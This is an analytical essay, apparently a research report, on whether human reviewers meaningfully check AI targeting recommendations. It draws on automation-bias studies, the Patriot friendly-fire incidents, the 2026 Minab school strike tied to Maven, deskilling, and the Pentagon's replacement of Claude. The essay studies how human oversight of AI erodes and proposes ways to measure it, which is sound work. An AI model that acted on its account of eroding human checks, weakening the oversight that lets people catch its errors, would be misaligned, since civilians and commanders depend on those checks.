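The error-catching rate *c* tends to fall as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are juggling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. The aircraft experiment could not test the effect of reliable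 advice because half of its advice was wrong.

In a made-up example, a system that is 90 per cent accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers catch 60 of them, so 40 wrong targets get through. An upgrade then raises accuracy to 98 per cent, and the reviewers relax until they catch only a tenth of the errors. They now catch two of the 20 errors, and 18 get through. If *f* is zero, the override rate has fallen from 6 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

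Fewer people die by mistake after the upgrade, so a commander would be right to prefer it. But the reviewers now prevent two wrong strikes instead of 60, because the machine makes fewer errors and they catch a smaller share of them. This matches the prediction that formal approval will stay in the procedure but change fewer outcomes. If the war moves to terrain the model was not trained on and accuracy drops back to 90 per cent, reviewers who still catch only a tenth of the errors will let 90 through, more than twice as many as before the upgrade.

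People can rely too little on a machine's advice and neglect their own checking at the same time. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment rather than because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A targeting officer with the same habits might overrule sound advice about a familiar district and accept a confident mistake about an unfamiliar one, and the override rate would combine both errors in one figure.

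Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. That makes sense for checking facts, but in targeting it would mean that nobody reviewed the AI's confident mistakes, which people are already inclined to check less. People would also make a smaller share of the decisions each time the software became more confident, and the efficiency argument for each step would be hard to fault.

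Telling reviewers to check more may not be enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that earlier attempts to reduce over-reliance, including some aimed at getting people to check more, had little success. This finding conflicts somewhat with the research in *Check the box!* on exposing people to errors during training, and neither concerns soldiers. An armed force that relies on such training should therefore measure whether its reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

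### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot missiles

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. This was algorithm aversion in the sense that people overruled a correct machine, though they may have acted out of fear rather than distrust of computers.

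Fifteen years later, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down allied aircraft, killing three people. In the third, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

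One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence found that Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The ministry also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training.

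A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. MIT Technology Review quotes the task force's finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft, so a sceptical operator would have had few ways to check the classification in time.

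CSET adds that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and that critics faulted the training for stressing rote drills over judgment. In some of the incidents, however, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, reflected on this history in a report for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Breaking Defense quotes him as calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

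Patriot's record also shows why crews trusted it. Breaking Defense counts 11 launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft, and Fox News reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Someone who approved every launch would have been right nine times out of 11. We can't calculate an override rate from the launches alone, because they don't include the false tracks that operators rejected.

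An order to override more often might have saved the Tornado, but it could also have let a ballistic missile through, and it would have been the wrong order for the Vincennes. Some tasks call for almost no human intervention. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. Armed forces therefore need people who overrule the machine when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Two forces with the same override rate can differ completely in how well their people do this.

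### What armed forces disclose

No armed force appears to have published how often its personnel overrule AI targeting recommendations. Most public information is either descriptions of procedure or accuracy figures, such as the Pentagon's 2024 result for Maven, which Tech Brew repeats. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE sets out Israel's rules for approving targets, but such rules don't show how often the approving officer rejects one.

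A published override rate would be useful even without a seeded-error test, provided the armed force also published the system's accuracy on the same recommendations. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they rejected, so the share of errors they caught (*c*) can be no higher than *r* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *r* is the override rate and *a* is the accuracy. If a system were 60 per cent accurate and reviewers overrode 2 per cent of its recommendations, they would have caught at most 5 per cent of its errors. If they overrode 30 per cent, they could have caught up to 75 per cent of its errors, and only a seeded-error test could then show whether they were rejecting the right recommendations.

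## What reviewers could not see before the Minab school strike

Reviewers can catch an error only if the information available to them shows it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from Iran's regular army. Anyone who checked the target nomination against those records would have found that they matched.

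### From naval base to school

The school is on the same block as IRGC navy buildings, on land that was originally part of their base, according to The New York Times (2026). By 2016 a wall separated the two. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite images and found that the school also gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

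In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the note never reached commanders because the analyst's software had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

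### The approval and the strike

The Pentagon has not published what the approver saw or how long the review took. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reconstructs the usual procedure from interviews with former military leaders. The compound would have been a "deliberate target", which staff choose in advance, and it probably came from a list the US has built over decades. Central Command maintains this list and military lawyers examine it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people recheck the targets. If something seems odd, they can have computer vision compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

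It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

A UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact". According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. One missile hit the school's lower floor, and a second soon hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first explosion.

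Reported death tolls for the Minab strike differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure as 157, including 123 children. YAC News gives at least 156. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* implies the same minimum, since it reports at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd.

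Iran's own figures are higher. Amnesty International (2026) cites a total of 168 from the Iranian authorities, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites at least 175 from them. A group of UN experts also reported at least 175 to the United Nations Human Rights Council in March. NPR's figure that month, carried by Michigan Public (2026), was at least 165. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. The UN mission's count is the best available because neither government produced it, although the mission relied partly on official Iranian statements.

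### How the explanation changed

According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), President Trump initially blamed Iran without providing evidence. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found American forces responsible. Human Rights Watch's summary adds that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the investigation told the Times they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data.

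A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a fixed site that analysts had identified long before. They also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. These sources are convincing about where the error came from but less so about what happened in the final review, because much of what they told Albergotti describes normal practice.

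The Los Angeles Times investigation then revealed the analyst's note, which changed the explanation from a failure to notice the school to a failure to pass on the information.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings. According to Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, the warnings were that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites two sources who said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

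The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they mentioned a school. Commanders could therefore have known that an entry was unreliable without knowing what was wrong with it. The UN mission similarly concluded that the US acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission called this recklessness and considered it a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

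The mission also mentions intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the other accounts leave out. Anzalone quotes a passage in which outdated intelligence is still the most likely explanation. These explanations could both be true if a recent tip about the commander made an old entry seem urgent. But that tip would also have given staff a reason to look at the building again.

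Bloomberg's investigation in September drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school site an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg described the software as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack.

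"Recommended" could mean that Maven identified the site as a target itself or that it added an existing entry to the day's list. The second reading fits better with a record that had been wrong for years. If it is right, Maven passed on a human error and may also have made it harder to doubt, because an old entry that reappears as a new recommendation can look like independent confirmation.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays more of Bloomberg's account, though its headline overstates it. The officials named several causes, including overreliance on AI, outdated satellite imagery and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Officials may prefer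 to blame the software, and Palantir its customer. But if both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. No published account contradicts this, but his statement doesn't establish whether that person could have known the target was a school.

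### Blaming the software or the institution

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if AI turns out to have played a role. Crootof, a law professor, attributes the strike to a deeply flawed target selection process and to the Pentagon's abandonment of its own measures for reducing civilian harm. In her view, blaming AI is another way of calling preventable deaths accidents. Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

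This is right about responsibility. People built the databases, left them unconnected and decided to go ahead despite the warnings. Several human reviews had also failed to catch the error in the entry, so a slower process without Maven might have approved the same strike. That seriously weakens the claim that Minab is a case of AI displacing human judgment.

But an institution can be at fault and also be growing more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to hand work to machines because it suits them, and a headquarters that trusts software to notice old data has done that. Crootof's account is consistent with this. Crootof objects to excusing the Pentagon, but also warns that a human in the loop is no solution by itself and that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster. The Pentagon's files would show whether staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had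 done it or would have skipped it anyway, which would settle how much AI contributed.

Even a full inquiry may not end the argument. Crootof cites the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner as a case of automation bias, in which the ship's computer mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as overruling a computer that was right. Experts still disagree after nearly four decades about whether the machine or the crew made the mistake, so an inquiry into Minab needs to preserve a record of what each person saw on the screen as well as who signed off.

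### A careful review of a wrong record

Suppose the file on the Minab compound labels it an IRGC naval facility, the coordinates match that label, and lawyers have examined the list that includes the compound. A reviewer could check the file carefully for an hour, find no contradiction, and still wrongly approve the strike.

The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, *c* in the formula for the override rate, can be split into two factors:

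c = v × d

Here *v* is the share of errors visible in the material reviewers look at, and *d* is the share of those that they catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong but only 40 of those errors are visible. Perfect reviewers catch all 40, so *d* is 100 per cent and *c* is 40 per cent. If they reject no correct nominations, the override rate is 4 per cent, and 60 wrong targets go through. More time with the same files can't reduce the 60, because it can only raise *d*, which is already at its maximum.

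More reviewers don't help either if they all use the same record. Two people who each miss a tenth of errors will together miss only one in a hundred, provided their misses are independent. But if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all read "naval facility" from the same database, their approvals all rest on the same piece of evidence. If all the planted mistakes in a seeded-error test are visible in the file, the test measures only *d*. To measure *c*, the testers would have to plant an outdated entry in a copy of the database and see whether anyone checks another source.

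Longer reviews can help if reviewers use the time to look outside the file, and before the Minab strike a few minutes with a search engine might have been enough.

It is sometimes hard to tell an error that reviewers could not see from one they overlooked. According to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, the imagery the military used was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. The separate entrances and the play area already existed by then, and Erfan describes a 2018 satellite image that shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Someone who had never seen the label might have recognised a school in that picture, but the label could easily have led them to take the pitch for part of a base. As Albergotti points out, reviewers who did not compare older and newer images had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

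### Age of the evidence and independent checks

Two indicators could detect this kind of failure. The first is the age of the newest evidence, meaning the time between a strike and the last observation that the target matched its description in the file. The date of the last review would miss the failure, because staff reviewed the Minab building repeatedly without correcting its entry. The date of the newest image can also understate the evidence's age. Seven-year-old imagery would give an age of seven years, but evidence of military use could not have been valid after the school moved in. If the wall marks that change, the label was at least nine years out of date.

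The longer ago staff last confirmed an entry, the more likely it is to be wrong. Suppose that one in 100 military buildings changes to civilian use each year. About one in 1,000 entries last confirmed a month ago will then be wrong, compared with about 68 in 1,000 last confirmed seven years ago. This rate is invented, but an army could estimate the real one from historical satellite images. It would be higher near a growing city than at a remote missile base.

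A headquarters should report the share of targets whose evidence is older than a set limit, because an average age can hide a small number of very old entries. If 950 targets have evidence from the past week and 50 have evidence from seven years ago, the median age is at most a week. At the same invented rate, the 50 old entries would include three or four buildings that had changed use, and the other 950 would probably include none. The age limit should depend on the type of target, perhaps hours for a mobile launcher and months for a building.

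The other indicator is the share of targets checked against an independent source. Two sources are independent if a mistake in one would not cause the same mistake in the other. DIA data, coordinates that Central Command derives from that data and a Maven recommendation based on both would count as one source. A business listing would count as a second source, and so would a new satellite image if the person interpreting it had not seen the label.

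If staff check 80 per cent of the 1,000 seven-year-old entries against a second source, and that source exposes three-quarters of the errors in the entries they check, they will find about 41 of the 68 wrong entries. Some of the other 27 will be entries nobody checked, and the rest will be entries on which the second source had no useful information. If a village has no internet listings, a search that finds no school there is weak evidence that the village has none. The indicator should therefore count only checks that could have exposed an error.

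Neither number can stop a strike. At Minab, the software apparently warned that the intelligence was old, and commanders went ahead. It would therefore help to report a third number, the share of approved targets with an unresolved warning. If 300 of 1,000 nominations have a warning and commanders approve all 300 without checking them, the data-age indicator worked but commanders ignored it. A high share points to people failing to hold back after being told of the risk, while a low share combined with old evidence suggests that the warnings never reached them.

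Checking every old entry would delay a campaign, and some real targets might escape in the meantime. Delay usually matters least for a fixed building, which will still be there the next day. It could have mattered more at Minab because surprise is valuable on the first day of a war and, if the UN mission's account is right, a senior commander might have left. Both are reasons to do the checks before the campaign starts. Central Command had been reviewing its targets before operations began, and the school had been there for years.

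### More AI as the remedy

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source intelligence and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

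These changes address the cause of the error better than an order to review more carefully would. They raise *v* in the formula. If Maven had placed a business listing next to the old label, a reviewer would have had a reason to stop. Software can also repeat the comparison for thousands of targets, which a human staff could not do in a day. A good flag would give reviewers more information, but someone would still have to judge whether the listing is current or whether the enemy has registered a barracks as a school.

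The reform also fits the prediction that AI will do a growing share of the work. After a failure that officials attributed partly to overreliance on Maven, the military began using Maven to flag old intelligence as well. Some staff had already assumed that it would do this when it apparently could not. Now that it can, that assumption is more reasonable and probably more common. Reviewers may start to treat an unflagged file as one that has passed, and so overlook an unflagged school, as participants in the electronic-prescribing research overlooked unflagged errors.

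The flags don't fix two earlier weaknesses. Maven can't correct the authoritative database, so a wrong entry stays there until a person changes it, and the analyst's note from 2019 shows how long that can take. A flag also doesn't oblige a commander to do anything. Commanders who bypassed warnings for speed in February could bypass better warnings in the next war, unless the new procedures block a strike until someone has resolved the warnings. The published descriptions don't mention such a block.

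Secrecy limits what the military can learn from the strike. Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Yet Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. As of early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigator submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. People made these choices, and more capable software would not have changed them.

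Jedlička, who expects people to push back against disempowerment, could point out that the military changed its procedures within seven months. That is evidence against the idea that nothing can be corrected once AI is in use. The evidence would be stronger if reviewers had also gained time, or the power to delay a strike until someone had checked the data. So far, the known changes mostly add work for the software and stricter rules for the people who use it.

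An exercise could show whether the flags support human checking or replace it. The organisers would turn the flags on for half the reviewers, leave some outdated entries unflagged, and record how often reviewers in each group consulted an outside source without being prompted. If those with the flags did so much less often, they would have come to depend on them, even if they approved fewer wrong targets overall.

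## Fewer staff, lost skills and the difficulty of turning back

About 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled urgent targets, and an assessment quoted by CSIS describes it as "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The comparison is the best-known figure on how much the software reduces staffing. If the figure is even roughly right, it bears on three of the predictions: that people will lose the capacity to check, that they will lose the ability to refuse, and that the change will be hard to reverse.

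### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The comparison comes from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which Georgetown's CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed in 2024. CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. Both present it as a gain in efficiency, in which far fewer people completed the targeting cycle to a similar standard. Neither gives an error rate for either cell when reporting the comparison. An exercise could hardly produce an error rate that would hold in war, because the organisers know what the targets are and no civilians live in them.

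The size of the staff reduction also depends on who counts as staff. The 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, a phrase that could include people who supported it from elsewhere. The figure of 20 apparently excludes the engineers who maintain Maven, the people who label its training images and the staff who run its data feeds. If 180 such people supported the 20, the reduction would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

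A tenfold saving would still be large, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to repeat it elsewhere. They propose similar software for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for planning air sorties, which currently takes 72 hours. They expect both tasks to need fewer people without losing quality or human judgment.

Cutting staff can make it less likely that anyone notices a mistake. Suppose ten people handle a target file and each has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a particular error. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 65 per cent of the time. With two people, the figure falls to 19 per cent. To match the ten, the two would each need a 41 per cent chance of spotting it. Better software might give them that by putting all the evidence on one screen.

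The calculation overstates the benefit of a larger staff, since people who read the same wrong record tend to miss the same error. Extra people also help only if someone listens to them. Before the Minab strike, an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but the note never reached the target database. Twenty people in one room might have passed it on more reliably than 2,000 spread over several organisations.

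Some of the people who might notice an error have gone for reasons largely unrelated to software. Livingstone, in an article also carried by Air Force Times, cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one. Nobody has suggested that an AI system took over their work. Staff numbers alone therefore can't show that automation is displacing human judgment, and anyone counting them should also record what, if anything, replaced each post.

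### Training people for work that may disappear

An institution can lose a skill before machines can do the work well. One cause is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and workers expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to train for it and more reason to spend on AI. The resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling.

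Kulveit and colleagues describe how employers in the economy may invest less in human skills when they expect AI to replace them, and the same could happen in an army. Suppose a headquarters expects software to read satellite images reliably within five years, and it takes five years to train a good imagery analyst. Training recruits today looks like a waste, so the headquarters halves its intake. If the software turns out to work well only in deserts, the headquarters will have too few analysts for a war in a forest. Buying better software will then be quicker than training more analysts, which would take five years.

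Never learning a skill differs from deskilling, in which people lose a skill through lack of practice. A refresher course may restore a lost skill, but it can do little for recruits who never had it. Senior analysts start out as junior ones, so if software takes over the simple identifications on which beginners practise, a shortage of experts may appear only a decade later, when the current ones retire.

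There is little public evidence that armed forces are already disinvesting in this way. Training in AI is expanding. In July 2026, instructors from a Pentagon task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An unnamed official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, a rule meant to force them to learn "a different skill". Neither example shows that anyone has stopped teaching the old skills. Finding out would require comparing the number of new analysts each year, and the hours they spend working without the software, before and after a headquarters adopted it.

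### Evidence of lost skill

The military writing on this subject is mostly argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, warn of "moral deskilling". They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by deliberating and acting, and a commander who repeatedly defers to software gets into the habit of not deliberating. On this view, AI can improve an officer's decisions while weakening the officer's judgment.

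Ringquist and Thompson consider it imprudent for officers to routinely ignore a useful AI tool. They recommend teaching the army's planning methods both with and without AI, partly because officers will sometimes have to work without it. They do not measure anyone's judgment, and they explicitly decline to say whether Israeli commanders in Gaza lost any of theirs.

Their argument is most convincing for tasks that required judgment. Deciding which of 50 suspicious buildings deserved a closer look probably helped staff learn when to hold fire, but copying detections from one system to another, as they did before Maven, did not. Software that takes over the copying may give an officer more time to deliberate, but if it also chooses the buildings, the officer gets less practice at making that choice.

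The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of about a fifth.

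The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall. The patients whom doctors examined without the AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts or whether a few weeks of unaided work would reverse it. Still, the study is direct evidence that experienced people can get worse at a visual search soon after they start using AI to help with it.

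Imagery analysts do a similar kind of search, so the result is a reason to test them, but it can't replace a test. It is weaker evidence about approving strikes, which also depends on law, intelligence and the value of the target. An army could copy the study's design cheaply. Before introducing the software, it would test analysts on images whose contents it had confirmed. It would then test them every few months on new images of equal difficulty, always with the software off. It would also test analysts at a headquarters that hadn't yet adopted the software, to see whether scores were falling for some other reason, such as the loss of experienced staff.

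A decline in analysts' unaided skill would matter even if the software never broke down, because an analyst who can no longer find a camouflaged launcher is less likely to notice when the software has missed one.

### Refusing to take part

Intelligence staff have sometimes refused to do their work. In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Israel's Unit 8200 signed an open letter refusing to take part in actions against Palestinians. They objected mainly to the surveillance of people unconnected to violence and the use of the resulting information for political control. The letter drew wide attention to the unit, but it was a general refusal and did not stop any particular strike.

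An earlier case came closer to that. According to Israeli press accounts, a lieutenant in the same unit withheld information that the air force needed to bomb a building in Gaza in January 2003, believing the strike was meant to kill whoever happened to be inside. The strike did not go ahead, and the army removed the lieutenant from the post. In April 2025 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 signed another letter, which urged the government to free the hostages in Gaza even if that meant ending the war. The letter protested against policy but did not declare a refusal to serve.

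None of these cases concerned a machine's recommendation. The officers who described Lavender to the journalist Abraham did so after working with it. Their disclosures may restrain future commanders, but they came too late to help the people who had been on its list.

The lieutenant's refusal had an effect because the lieutenant knew what the information was for and the air force lacked another quick way to get it. Software can remove both conditions. "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when a suspect entered a house, so nobody had to decide whether to report the arrival. An analyst who accepts or rejects labels on satellite images may not know which ones will lead to a strike.

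A smaller staff is also less likely to include anyone who would refuse. Forty-three people are about 2 per cent of a staff of 2,000, and they are enough to sign a letter that a government has to answer. If 2 per cent of analysts would refuse and a headquarters chose 20 analysts at random, there would be about a two in three chance that none of them would refuse.

But a small cell can give each member more leverage. If only two people in a cell of 20 know how to assess damage to a hospital, one of them could delay an attack by walking out. The headquarters would then need a qualified substitute, and it would have fewer available if it had stopped investing in that skill because it expected to automate the work. Automation could therefore make refusal more effective until the software took over that task too.

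Refusal can also come from outside the chain of command, because companies and their engineers decide what to supply and on what terms. Google's employees used that power in 2018, and Anthropic used it in 2026. Responsibility for a strike stays with the military, according to Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director of Central Command. Livingstone quotes her as saying in March 2026 that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", and "not a machine or a software engineer".

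### The order to remove Claude

In July 2025, Anthropic accepted a Pentagon contract that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that when the contract was renegotiated, the Pentagon asked the company to drop those restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

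The two disputed restrictions didn't cover decision support, so they allowed a language model to rank targets for a person to approve. The military used Claude through Maven in the war against Iran, which began at the end of that month. The dispute was therefore about who sets the limits on military AI, and it didn't settle how much a headquarters should rely on the software.

By April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small AI companies that compete with Anthropic and had previously struggled for attention (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

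The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck it down as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. But the government could not punish the company more widely for refusing its terms. The Pentagon had also made the designation under a second law, and that case went to an appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

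The removal went ahead in the meantime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's, said the Pentagon had planned to finish the removal by the end of August, but Claude was part of several systems and the work overran.

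Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Both men had reason to present the change as painless, and neither offered a comparison of errors before and after it.

The episode counts against the idea that armed forces can't undo their dependence on AI. During a year of war, officials ordered a model taken out of classified systems that relied on it, and they had removed it within about eight months. Judges examined the order, and one court limited what the government could do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warned of a state whose supplier effectively determines its options, and here the state got rid of a supplier that had tried to limit those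 options. Many people would also say that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army uses its tools.

But the Pentagon replaced one language model with several others, and there is no sign that any headquarters went back to working without one. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several models available, no supplier can easily interrupt the work by withdrawing, so the system as a whole becomes harder to stop. Officials also gain more control over each company, which has less power to refuse their terms. Anthropic lost the contract because it refused, and the Pentagon got its terms from other companies.

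Officials gained most of the power Anthropic lost, so the dispute is better evidence of power moving between people than of power moving to machines.

### Maven becomes permanent

Maven was expanding while Claude was being phased out. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. In a memo quoted by CSIS, Feinberg called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking as the cornerstone" of the military's plan to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. According to Livingstone, he also used the memo to push all branches of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September.

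Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which supplies it, says the number has doubled every six months for over two years, and CSIS extrapolates from that claim to a current total of about 80,000. That total doesn't distinguish officers who approve targets from people who open the map once a month. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, but doesn't show how the money would be split between them.

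Unlike an experiment, which ends unless somebody renews it, a permanent programme with a budget line, trained users and contractors tends to continue until somebody stops it. Congress can still refuse the request, and a later government can cancel the programme, even as its users and funding grow. In April 2025, Congress's auditors gave Congress some reason for doubt when they found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the wider plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

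Stopping also becomes harder as the old staff disappear. By the claimed ratio, a cell of 20 without Maven could do about a hundredth of its present work. To restore the rest by the methods of 2003, the headquarters would need 1,980 more people, which would take almost ten years if it could train 200 a year. The real ratio is probably much smaller, and a commander could also accept fewer targets. But the example shows why swapping the language model inside Maven is a weak test of reversibility, because the staff kept the same platform and the new model did the old one's job.

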